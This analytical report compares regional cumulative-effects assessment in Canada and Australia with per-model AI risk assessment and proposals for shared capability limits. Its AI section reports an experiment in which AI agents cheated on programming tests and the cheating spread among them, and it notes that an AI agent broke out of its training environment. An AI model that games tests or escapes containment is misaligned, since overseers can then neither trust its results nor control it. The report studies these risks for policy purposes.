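Canada's Impact Assessment Act, in force since August 2019, lets the federal environment minister order an assessment of existing and future activities in a region, either by a committee or by the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada. The minister can share the work with a province or an Indigenous governing body. Anyone can request a regional assessment, and the minister must respond with reasons. Officials who later assess a project in the region must consider the regional findings but need not follow them.

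Once a regional assessment is finished, the minister can also exempt certain projects in the region from assessment if they meet conditions set out in a regulation, according to the Government of Canada's *Regulatory Impact Analysis Statement*. The government argues that this lets officials concentrate on the projects with the greatest potential for harm. The Act gives the minister no matching power to cap total development in a region.

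This fits older Canadian practice. *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment*, by Blakley, Noble and MacLean, reports that cumulative effects assessment under Canadian regulation has mainly aimed to support decisions about projects.

The government has begun five regional assessments, which have moved at very different speeds.

| Region | Launched or agreed | Final report |
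|---|---|---|
| Exploratory drilling east of Newfoundland | April 2019 | February 2020 |
| Ring of Fire, Ontario | February 2020 | Due around July 2027 |
| St. Lawrence River, Quebec | July 2020 | None by early 2025 |
| Offshore wind, Newfoundland and Labrador | March 2023 | January 2025 |
| Offshore wind, Nova Scotia | March 2023 | January 2025 |

### Drilling off Newfoundland

The first regional assessment covered exploratory drilling for oil and gas in an area of more than 735,000 square kilometres, about twice the size of Germany. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, it began on 15 April 2019, when federal and provincial ministers signed an agreement. The committee sent its report to the minister ten and a half months later, on 29 February 2020. In its covering letter, published by the agency (2020), the committee said its recommendations would help make the assessment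 of future drilling more effective and efficient. A mapping tool to support decisions was to follow by the end of May.

The exemption took effect on 4 June 2020, a few days after the mapping tool was due. Companies that met the regulation's conditions no longer needed a federal impact assessment to drill an exploratory well in the area. The campaign group Sierra Club Canada had counted nine projects, with up to 144 wells, that could benefit, and warned that they would "immediately get approved". This was an exaggeration, because drillers still needed permission from the offshore regulator.

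Environmental groups challenged both the regional assessment and the exemption in court, according to a ruling on the Federal Court of Appeal's website. The environmental law charity Ecojustice calls the assessment flawed and says the public had no real opportunity to give input on important environmental issues. It also reports that the Federal Court dismissed the case.

The government's case for the exemption has some merit. Exploratory wells resemble one another, so another assessment of the same kind of drilling in the same waters may add little to earlier ones. Project reviews also rarely lead to refusals, so dropping them may reduce protection less than the critics suggest.

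But Duinker and Greig wanted to relieve small projects of cumulative analysis because someone else would already have worked out how much stress the region could take. Conditions on individual wells govern how a company drills but don't limit the total number of wells. If nobody limits or regularly reviews that number, the exemption has the same flaw as the 5% test in the caribou example, which each developer could pass while the total grew.

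East Coast Environmental Law's *The Newfoundland and Labrador Regional Assessment of Offshore Exploratory and Gas Drilling* (2021) explains that regional assessments are supposed to guide later decisions while accounting for cumulative effects. The most important decision that followed the assessment off Newfoundland was to stop assessing individual exploratory wells.

### Offshore wind and the St. Lawrence

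The two offshore wind assessments came at a better time, before anyone had built a wind farm off either province. The committees took about 22 months and advised on where turbines would conflict least with wildlife and with fishing and other uses of the sea. In 2025 the federal and provincial governments designated the first areas for wind farms off Nova Scotia.

This kind of planning can prevent some harm that a project review can't. Once a company has spent years designing a wind farm for one site, officials have little chance of moving it, as Berwick Bank showed. But it is too early to say whether the assessments will limit the combined effect of several farms on seabirds. The minister could also use them to exempt wind farms from individual assessment, as happened with the Newfoundland wells.

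The Mohawk Council of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, requested the St. Lawrence assessment, and the minister agreed to it in July 2020. More than four years later, the assessment had still not produced a final report, so its results could not yet be evaluated.

### The Ring of Fire

The Ring of Fire is an area in the far north of Ontario, partly in North America's largest wetland, where companies hope to mine nickel, chromite, copper and gold. It has no year-round road access and very little industry, so it is close to an ideal case for assessing a region before development.

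Aroland First Nation, a conservation group and a university law clinic asked for a regional assessment in late 2019, and the minister agreed in February 2020. The agency then spent about three years on a draft framework. The environmental news site The Narwhal reported that then-minister Steven Guilbeault agreed to scrap the draft and start again with First Nations. Fifteen First Nations and the agency finished the new terms of reference in January 2025. The assessment is meant to take 30 months from then, but First Nations have repeatedly said they need more time.

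The partners' first findings, in the Regional Assessment Working Group's *Interim Report for the Regional Assessment*, are mostly about what the region lacks. Monitoring there has been sparse, short-term and underfunded, so too little is known about past and present conditions. The group wants comprehensive monitoring to start immediately and "before any development occurs". It also wants the federal government to address gaps in health care before anyone considers more development. Many of its First Nations delegates have to fit the assessment around emergencies in their own communities.

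Ontario has some of the missing data, on caribou, polar bears and other species, but has not shared them, according to The Narwhal's account of the report. The province has taken no part in the assessment, although it controls most of the land and minerals.

Governments have not waited for the results:

- In February 2026 the federal government decided not to require an impact assessment for Eagle's Nest, a mine proposed by the company Wyloo. Global News quoted the agency's president as saying that other federal and provincial laws could address people's concerns.
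- On 25 June, construction began on a 107-kilometre road from the Webequie First Nation towards the mining area, as Casey (2026), in *Northern Ontario First Nation begins building road to the Ring of Fire*, reported.
- In August the federal government approved that road in the "public interest". Its own impact assessment had warned of "irreversible" harm to the environment and Indigenous ways of life, according to Yadav (2026), in *Attawapiskat group taking feds to court over Ring of Fire road*. A local group, Friends of the Attawapiskat River, has gone to court over the approval.
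- In October the prime minister promised $1 billion for roads to the region, matching Ontario's contribution (Casey (2026), in *Feds investing $1 billion for road to Ring of Fire in Ontario*).

The road is one of three that together would open the region to mining, so much of its effect will come from the projects it makes possible. A regional assessment could examine the three roads and the mines together and compare that future with one in which the region stays roadless, but construction will have been under way for about a year by the time the final report is due.

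Pausing all development from February 2020 until then would also have made Webequie, a partner in the regional assessment, wait more than seven years for the road. Webequie wants the road because people can now reach the community only by air or over winter ice. The first framework failed because it did not treat First Nations as equal partners, so a faster assessment on those terms would not have been a good solution either. But the government could have paid for monitoring along the routes in 2020, while it negotiated over who would lead the assessment.

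The interim report states that the regional assessment is "not a decision-making process". The federal and Ontario governments could still approve mining even if the final report advised against it.

### The Supreme Court's 2023 opinion and later changes

In October 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada advised, by five judges to two, that the main part of the Impact Assessment Act was unconstitutional because it let federal officials judge projects on effects outside federal authority. Parliament amended the Act in June 2024 to focus on effects within federal jurisdiction, such as those on fish, migratory birds and Indigenous peoples.

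Federal assessors can study forest loss across a region, but the federal government usually has no power to refuse a mine for that reason alone. This makes provincial cooperation more important to regional assessment.

Other changes are meant to speed up approvals. Under the Building Canada Act of 2025, the cabinet can list a project as being in the national interest, which in effect approves it before officials set its conditions. The federal government is also negotiating "one project, one review" agreements with provinces, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Ottawa won't back down on Ring of Fire environmental assessment*. A single review can avoid duplicated work but still covers only one project.

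### How Australian law misses small losses

Australia's main national environmental law is the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act). Anyone planning an action likely to have a significant impact on a nationally protected matter, such as a threatened species or an important wetland, must refer it to the federal environment minister. They make the first judgement about whether the impact is likely to be significant. Thousands of landowners may each clear a small patch of habitat and reasonably decide that the impact of their own clearing isn't significant.

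In *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (2019), Michelle Ward and colleagues compared maps of potential habitat for Australia's threatened species and ecological communities with records of land clearing between 2000 and 2017, then checked which clearing had been referred to the federal government. They found that about 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat had been cleared, 93% of it without referral.

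Not all of that 93% was necessarily illegal. Some of the clearing fell under exemptions, and state governments had approved some of it. The maps also show potential habitat, which may include land where a species no longer lives. But whether or not the clearing was legal, the federal system examined only about one in every 14 hectares cleared, so even a perfect assessment of every referred project would have missed most of the cumulative loss.

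In 2020 Graeme Samuel, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, completed an official review of the Act. He concluded that the Act was ineffective and that Australia's environment was in overall decline, and he recommended enforceable national standards. The lawyers Hill, Feuerherdt and Carey note in *EPBC Act reforms* (2025) that the review also called for planning across whole landscapes to deal with cumulative impacts. The Act already provided for "bioregional plans", but governments had seldom used them.

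### Australia's 2025 reform

On 28 November 2025, Australia's Parliament passed a major reform that kept the EPBC Act but rewrote much of it. The *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) contains almost 380 pages of amendments to the EPBC Act.

The new bioregional plans divide land or sea into zones. In a development zone, a company can register a project of an approved type instead of seeking individual approval. It must follow the plan's conditions and usually pay a restoration charge. Coal, oil and gas production cannot use this route. In a conservation zone, the plan bans specified types of project, and breaking the ban can be a crime.

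The law includes a test of cumulative harm. Before making a plan, the minister must be satisfied that compensation will outweigh the combined remaining damage from each type of project. Suppose a development zone has room for 30 wind farms, and each would clear 40 hectares of a threatened bird's habitat. The minister must consider all 1,200 hectares, and restoration must benefit the birds more than the clearing harms them. Under the old system, there might have been 30 separate decisions, each covering only 40 hectares.

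One weakness of the plans is that the minister can exempt a project from the ban in a conservation zone in exceptional circumstances or in the national interest, though not if it produces fossil fuels. Canadian ministers have used similar discretion to approve the Jackpine mine expansion and the Webequie road. Another weakness is that the minister can use these zones to regulate a type of project only if such projects are likely to have a significant impact. Clearing that is too small to count as significant could therefore continue, even in a conservation zone, and may account for much of what Ward and colleagues found. The reform narrows some older exemptions for logging and land clearing, which may bring some of this clearing into the system.

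The third weakness is that the plans depend on compensation, which can arrive late or fail. Britain has taken the same risk with its seabirds.

Australia's system is still taking shape. The government planned to open a new national regulator on 1 July 2026, with duties that include reviewing bioregional plans, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australia consults further on EPBC Act reforms*. It also consulted on new standards for protected species and places and for offsets (measures to compensate for damage). By August critics were calling the standards "vague" and "toothless", according to *'Historic' environmental standards slammed as 'vague' and 'toothless'* in The Point, an outlet run by the Australia Institute, a think tank.

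The first regional plans do not use the strongest powers. In May 2026 the federal and Queensland governments published two drafts, one for wind farms around Collinsville and one for mining around Julia Creek and Richmond. The Queensland Government's *Speeding up environmental assessments through bioregional guidance plans* (2026) describes both as guidance plans. The minister must consider a guidance plan when deciding on a project, but the plan creates no binding zones. The governments asked the public whether to develop the drafts into binding plans later.

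Guidance could still persuade developers to site wind farms away from important habitat, especially if they see the map before they choose a site, but it cannot stop them from choosing that habitat.

### The Melbourne grasslands

Australia has already tried the arrangement at the centre of the new law, in which developers pay for conservation elsewhere instead of seeking individual approval. In 2010 the federal government endorsed a strategic assessment of Melbourne's planned growth. Builders in the growth areas could clear protected grassland without separate federal approvals. In return, the state of Victoria promised to create a 15,000-hectare grassland reserve west of the city and a 1,200-hectare woodland reserve, both by 2020.

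These grassland communities once covered more than a third of Victoria, and less than 5% remains, so they were worth a serious effort to protect. Protecting two large areas also made more ecological sense than asking each builder to save a small patch between housing estates, where weeds could easily take over. Assessing projects one at a time is a poor way to make this kind of choice.

*Protecting Critically Endangered Grasslands* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2020), a state audit, found that the government had acquired 10% of the grassland reserve and none of the woodland reserve by the deadline. The delay had reduced the land's ecological value and raised the cost of restoring it. The Victorian National Parks Association (2020), a conservation group, cited the auditor's finding that the programme's estimated cost had risen by about 80%.

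Progress since then has been slow. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office reports in *Follow-up* that by 2025 the state had acquired 26% of the grassland reserve and made no progress on the woodland reserve. The acquired grassland area had grown by about 2,400 hectares in five years. At that rate, Victoria would complete the grassland reserve in the late 2040s.

How Victoria pays for the reserves helps explain the delay. The state buys the land with fees that developers pay as they build, and in 2020 the responsible department expected to recover its full costs only by 2062. To finish by 2020, the state would have had to spend most of the money decades before collecting it.

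The programme's record looks much better against the clearing so far than against its deadline. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (2020) found that it was keeping pace with development, with two hectares protected for every hectare cleared. Since the state had acquired about 1,500 hectares, this implies that builders had cleared roughly 750.

But the ratio can be misleading, because most of the reserve was meant to protect grassland that already existed. When a builder clears one hectare and the state buys two, there is still one hectare less than before. The purchase makes up for this only if the two hectares would otherwise have been lost or degraded, or if the state restores them to better condition. Land awaiting purchase can also deteriorate, and the auditor found that delays had already reduced its value.

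There have been some gains for wildlife. Marshall (2026), who coordinates a network of grassland groups, calls the latest conservation audit a "mixed report card" and notes that the reserve has more striped legless lizards, a threatened species, than expected. The programme's own newsletter, *Summer 2026 edition* (2026), reports almost 4,000 hectares permanently protected and more than 18,000 seedlings planted.

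State law requires the Victorian Commissioner for Environmental Sustainability to audit the programme's conservation results every two years. The audit for 2024 came out at the end of 2025. Regular audits are a strength that most project approvals lack, because outsiders can use them to compare what was promised with what was done, but so far they have not made the state buy the land on time.

### Limits, information or exemption

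None of these exercises has set a binding limit on total harm to a region. The offshore wind assessments provided information early enough to influence where projects go, while the Ring of Fire assessment is providing it after some of the main decisions. The Newfoundland and Melbourne assessments mainly exempted projects from individual review. In exchange, Victoria accepted a firm obligation to protect a certain amount of land, but this did not require clearing to stop if the state failed to protect that amount.

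In both countries, exemptions came sooner than protection. This can happen without bad faith, because a minister can exempt hundreds of wells with one regulation, while a state that wants a reserve has to raise money, negotiate with many landowners and control weeds for years. Developers also have a strong interest in getting the exemption, and no group with similar resources has the same interest in the reserve.

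Australia's conservation zones could come closer to a binding limit than any other measure. A boundary on a map is easier to enforce than a percentage limit, because officials can see whether a mine is inside it without adding up the effects of fifteen other projects. The zones would also apply before a developer has spent money on a site. Their value will depend on how much important habitat they include and how often ministers grant exemptions, and neither is known yet.

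Provinces and states can weaken the regional approach in both countries. Canada's federal government can assess a region without the province's help, but the Ring of Fire assessment has less data and less influence because Ontario stayed out. Australia's federal government cannot make a bioregional plan unless the state agrees. State agreement should make the finished plans more effective, but a state that wants rapid development can refuse, or agree only if the conservation zones are small. In *Federal environmental reform*, the law firm Allens similarly expected the success of earlier pilot programmes in four states to depend on cooperation at every level of government.

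The evidence covers only a handful of cases, and only Melbourne's has run long enough for its promises to be checked against results. Still, it suggests that Victoria could have improved the exchange by opening each part of the growth areas to building only after buying a matching share of both reserves. Developers would then have had a reason to press the government to buy the land, and a missed target would have delayed new housing as well as the reserves.

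## Whether AI risk accumulates, and what the record predicts for per-model assessment

AI companies also assess risk one product at a time. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its operators might lose control of it. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test, in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

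The test measures marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports this measure because it helps keep restrictions in proportion. But it warns that "layering minor marginal risk upon minor marginal risk indefinitely" could add up to a large increase in total risk. It therefore recommends that companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable, much as critics of project-level assessment want governments to set limits for a region.

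The environmental record is relevant only if AI risk accumulates in a similar way to environmental effects. It could accumulate through repeated chances of a catastrophe, gradual damage to society, or AI systems influencing one another.

### Repeated chances of a catastrophe

Suppose each new model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone starts with its help. If the chances are independent, the probability that fifty releases cause no catastrophe is 0.999^50, or 95.1%. The total risk is therefore 4.9%, although every developer can truthfully report a risk of 0.1% per model.

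If, however, one fact decides the outcome for all fifty models, the total risk stays at 0.1%. That fact might be whether AI can guide a novice through making a deadly virus or whether every novice would fail at some laboratory step, whatever the model told them. A developer would then be right to say that its model adds nothing because others already offer the same help.

Real models probably fall between these cases, since companies use similar data and methods but different safeguards. If half of each model's risk came from a shared cause and half were independent, the total for fifty releases would be about 2.5%. A shared cause makes the total risk lower, but many models might fail at the same time and do more damage.

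Risk can also rise from one model to the next. If a regulator allows any model up to 15% riskier than the latest one on the market, ten companies could in turn release models that are each 10% riskier than the last, and all ten would pass. The tenth would be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as risky as the model they started from. A fixed limit of twice the original risk would stop the eighth release. The same shifting baseline let fifteen developers take 46% of a caribou herd's habitat.

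However, a fixed limit on each model would do nothing about the fifty releases at 0.1%. They are all equally risky, and the total grows only because there are so many.

### Gradual damage to society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. A "decisive" catastrophe is sudden and has a single cause, such as a superintelligent system that seizes control. An "accumulative" one follows a series of smaller harms that weaken institutions until a further shock makes them collapse.

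Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative AI risk with a story set in 2040. Faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

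The story describes a possible path but gives no evidence of how likely it is. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms by arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This looks optimistic given ecologists' experience with lakes, which are much simpler than societies. O'Brien and colleagues tested early warning signals on long records from nine lakes, and most of the signals did no better than chance.

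A second objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This is true, but connections also let unaffected regions send help.

Gradual damage would matter even if it never led to collapse. If AI-written propaganda made elections slightly less honest each year, people would be worse off well before any collapse. Testing one model before its release would be unlikely to reveal this harm, because it depends on what millions of people do with many companies' models over several years. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, alongside central control of the most advanced AI development.

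### How one AI agent's cheating spreads to others

Tests of a single model can also miss how it behaves among others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction). Each agent received a programming problem with a test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to trick the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

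Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

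This is good evidence for a synergistic effect, like the effect on the caribou herd that lost both its corridor and its small patches of habitat. An assessor who tested 1,000 agents separately would expect about 70 to cheat. If all of them had seen an accepted cheat, the number could be closer to 940.

The evidence has limits. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and each network consisted of copies of one model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

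That last result suggests that a developer could test for some interactions before release by letting a model see other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends. Testing every combination would be harder, because twenty models make 190 pairs and a twenty-first would add 20 more.

### Where the comparison with the environment fails

Each mine in a caribou range removes more habitat, but a new AI model often replaces an older one. Suppose a model in full use carries a 0.1% risk each year. Ten such models running side by side would carry about 1% a year if their risks were independent. If they replaced one another, or divided the same users among them, the yearly risk would stay near 0.1%. Risk would still accumulate over the years, but the rate would not depend on the number of models.

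A new model can also reduce total risk, which a mine in caribou habitat rarely does. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a commercial interest in this being true, but the claim is plausible for computer security, where a model that helps attackers find flaws can also help defenders fix them first. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

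Replacement does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run it. A company can switch off a model on its own computers within hours, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Open-weight releases are therefore more like roads and dams than fishing quotas, and officials would have to set any limit before release.

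The comparison with cumulative environmental effects is weakest for a decisive catastrophe. If one AI system could take over, there might be no series of smaller harms to add up, and a thorough assessment of that system would be the right approach, as it is for a single very large mine. But a mining regulator can learn from a mistake, which may be impossible after a decisive catastrophe.

Total AI risk also has no agreed measure. Assessors can add hectares of habitat or tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a unit that combines the risk of a pandemic with a loss of trust in elections. Even the 0.1% risk per release in the example would be almost impossible to verify from experience, because it would take about 3,000 independent releases without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher.

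### What current rules ask about other companies' models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If developers of the most capable models sign the safety chapter, they agree to assess "systemic" risks from their own models. The code lists interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of such risks but does not call for an estimate of the combined risk from all companies' models.

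The code also lets a developer do less work if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. This condition is stricter than the 15% test in the example because it allows almost no increase in risk, but it still doesn't limit how many equally risky models companies can release.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier (most capable) AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a "single incident". Gradual damage to society therefore falls outside the definition, however large the total.

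The California law does avoid the common error of letting developers dismiss dangerous instructions on the grounds that a rival's model already provides them. Its exclusion for information that people can already get in similar form applies only if they can get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, does not require an estimate of the total either.

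An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. These frameworks mainly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI, and many of the measures are voluntary. They often do not link a model's capabilities to possible real-world effects, which would be necessary before adding up the risks of several models.

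OpenAI's framework considers other companies' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its requirement to review the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. This information could help estimate the total risk, but OpenAI uses it to judge whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

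The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The case for the clause depends on whether attackers would switch models. Suppose 100 attackers use each company's model. OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of them and the rival's stop 50, so 51 attackers succeed in total. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 60, the total would rise to 90, even though OpenAI would still be stricter than its rival. But if all 200 attackers would use whichever model was easier to misuse, 100 would succeed in either case.

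This is the fossil fuel companies' substitution argument in another form, and it needs the same kind of evidence. The condition about overall risk should prevent the increase from 51 to 90, but the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether it has met the condition.

For open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends matching the level of scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model well below the frontier would need only light measures, such as a simplified evaluation. This saves effort on models that add little, but because the frontier keeps advancing, a model that needed intensive checks one year might need only light ones two years later, even though it could do just as much harm. That would be reasonable if defences had improved, so assessors should check whether they have. The framework notes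 that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

### The proposals for shared limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. A follow-up essay on 30 November proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

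The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives more detail. Companies would have to assess frontier models when they began training them or using them internally, and a government agency could block a training run. The outside evaluators would work much as bank examiners do. To slow frontier development, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A company whose model crossed a threshold would need matching safeguards.

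This would correct a weakness of environmental assessment, in which the developer usually supplies most of the evidence. Assessing models during training would also reveal some that companies later abandon, which approval rates don't count. But an agency that judged each model only by its own capabilities and safeguards could still approve fifty models that each pose a small risk without considering their combined risk.

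Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step", but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop.

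Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped pacing might gain a year or two. The figures depend on a speculative model, but the reason for the short delays is convincing.

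On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the rules to apply to everyone so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September, it halted work on its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment, and it says the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage.

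OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as wanting a measure for comparing developers. Pachocki also published the company's scores, although they could help its competitors.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect the later stage of training in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Companies could easily game it, and a limit would encourage them to rely more on that later stage.

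Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved on a broad index of capabilities at about 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov warns it may not, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate still supports Kaplan's objection, and a regulator who watched only perplexity could miss a growing danger, just as Alberta's annual averages did not show the hourly peaks at Lower Camp.

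A common capability limit would stop the series of 10% increases in the example, as long as companies did not keep loosening it without better safeguards. It would limit each model but not the total, because any number of companies could release models just below it. OpenAI has not proposed a level for the first limit or anyone to enforce it. Amodei proposes an enforcer, but Congress has not yet created one.

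### Seven predictions

The environmental record is a better guide to how companies and officials behave than to how AI risk behaves. An AI company that wants to release a model and supplies most of the evidence about it is in much the same position as a mining company. If governments and companies continue to assess models one at a time, one would expect the following in 2027 and 2028:

1. Fewer than half of developers' published risk reports will analyse the combined risk from their own and other companies' models. Fewer than half of the American environmental assessments in two samples from the 1990s mentioned cumulative impacts.
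2. Reports that do mention rivals' models will mostly use them to argue that the new model adds little risk, as assessors did when caribou habitat was already degraded.
3. Most reports that compare a model with existing ones will choose models less than a year old. Almost none will add up the increase in risk since a fixed date.
4. Developers will release at least nine in ten of the models that cross one of their own danger thresholds, usually on the grounds that safeguards reduce the risk enough. Canadian governments approved 64 of 65 projects involving caribou, most of them because of promised mitigation.
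5. At least one large developer will publicly cite a rival's model as a reason to relax a safeguard.
6. If companies or governments adopt a numerical limit on capability, the first model to reach it will lead to further study or a higher limit, and not to a halt of more than six months. Alberta's triggers mostly led to investigation.
7. The first penalties under the California and New York laws will be for missing, late or inaccurate documents, and the models concerned will stay on the market. American agencies that lost in court over environmental documents could usually rewrite them and approve the project again.

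Two people could check the first three predictions by scoring the reports independently, as Hague and colleagues did for British marine assessments. The prediction about releases is harder to check because a company can abandon a dangerous model without telling anyone. Such models would be missing from the data, just as withdrawn projects are missing from the caribou figure.

Some evidence already counts against the prediction that a limit will not lead to a long halt. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. No law required either company to do this, and most mining companies have done less to protect caribou. But Anthropic's delay is so far much shorter than six months, and neither company has promised to give up a model permanently.

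### Few developers and frequent releases

American agencies write thousands of environmental assessments a year, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. A regulator could therefore read every risk report and consider several models together, as the British government did with wind farms off Norfolk when it approved two and refused a third. The leading companies also know a good deal about one another, and OpenAI and Anthropic have now exchanged figures they used to keep secret, so their reports are less likely to ignore other companies' models. The argument that each contribution is too small to matter is also weaker for AI, because a leading company's models may account for a large share of the total risk.

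A shared limit is also more likely to hold than the sixth prediction suggests, because a small number of companies can negotiate directly and watch one another. But each company also has more to gain by breaking an agreement. A government might hesitate to stop one of the few companies it considers important to national security, much as Canada's cabinet, which strongly supported the oil sands, approved the Jackpine mine.

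With so few companies, the percentages in the predictions are also less reliable. If three companies each built four models that crossed a danger threshold, and one company withheld all four of its models, the release rate would be 67% instead of 100%. The prediction of nine in ten would then be wrong even if the other two companies behaved as expected.

None of this applies to the many businesses and individuals who modify open-weight models or build products with them. Each one's contribution can be as small as a patch of habitat that an Australian landowner cleared without federal review. The environmental comparison therefore remains strong for gradual damage to society, even if only a few companies could cause a decisive catastrophe.

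A mining company may apply once for a mine that lasts for decades, but an AI company returns with a new model within months. A regulator who finds a gap in one report can ask for the missing analysis in the next, so faults need not last as long as they have in environmental assessment. Repeated review doesn't guarantee correction, however. In the oil sands, federal scientists pointed out the same missing data in five successive reviews.

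The prediction about recent comparison models becomes stronger when releases are frequent. At three releases a year, ten increases of 10% would take a little over three years, and an assessor who compared each model only with the one before would record a series of modest changes. The increases may also be getting larger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two.

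Frequent releases also make it harder to learn from what happens after each one. A survey of AI's effect on public trust, like river monitoring, might take decades to reveal a slow change, and by then companies would have replaced the models dozens of times.
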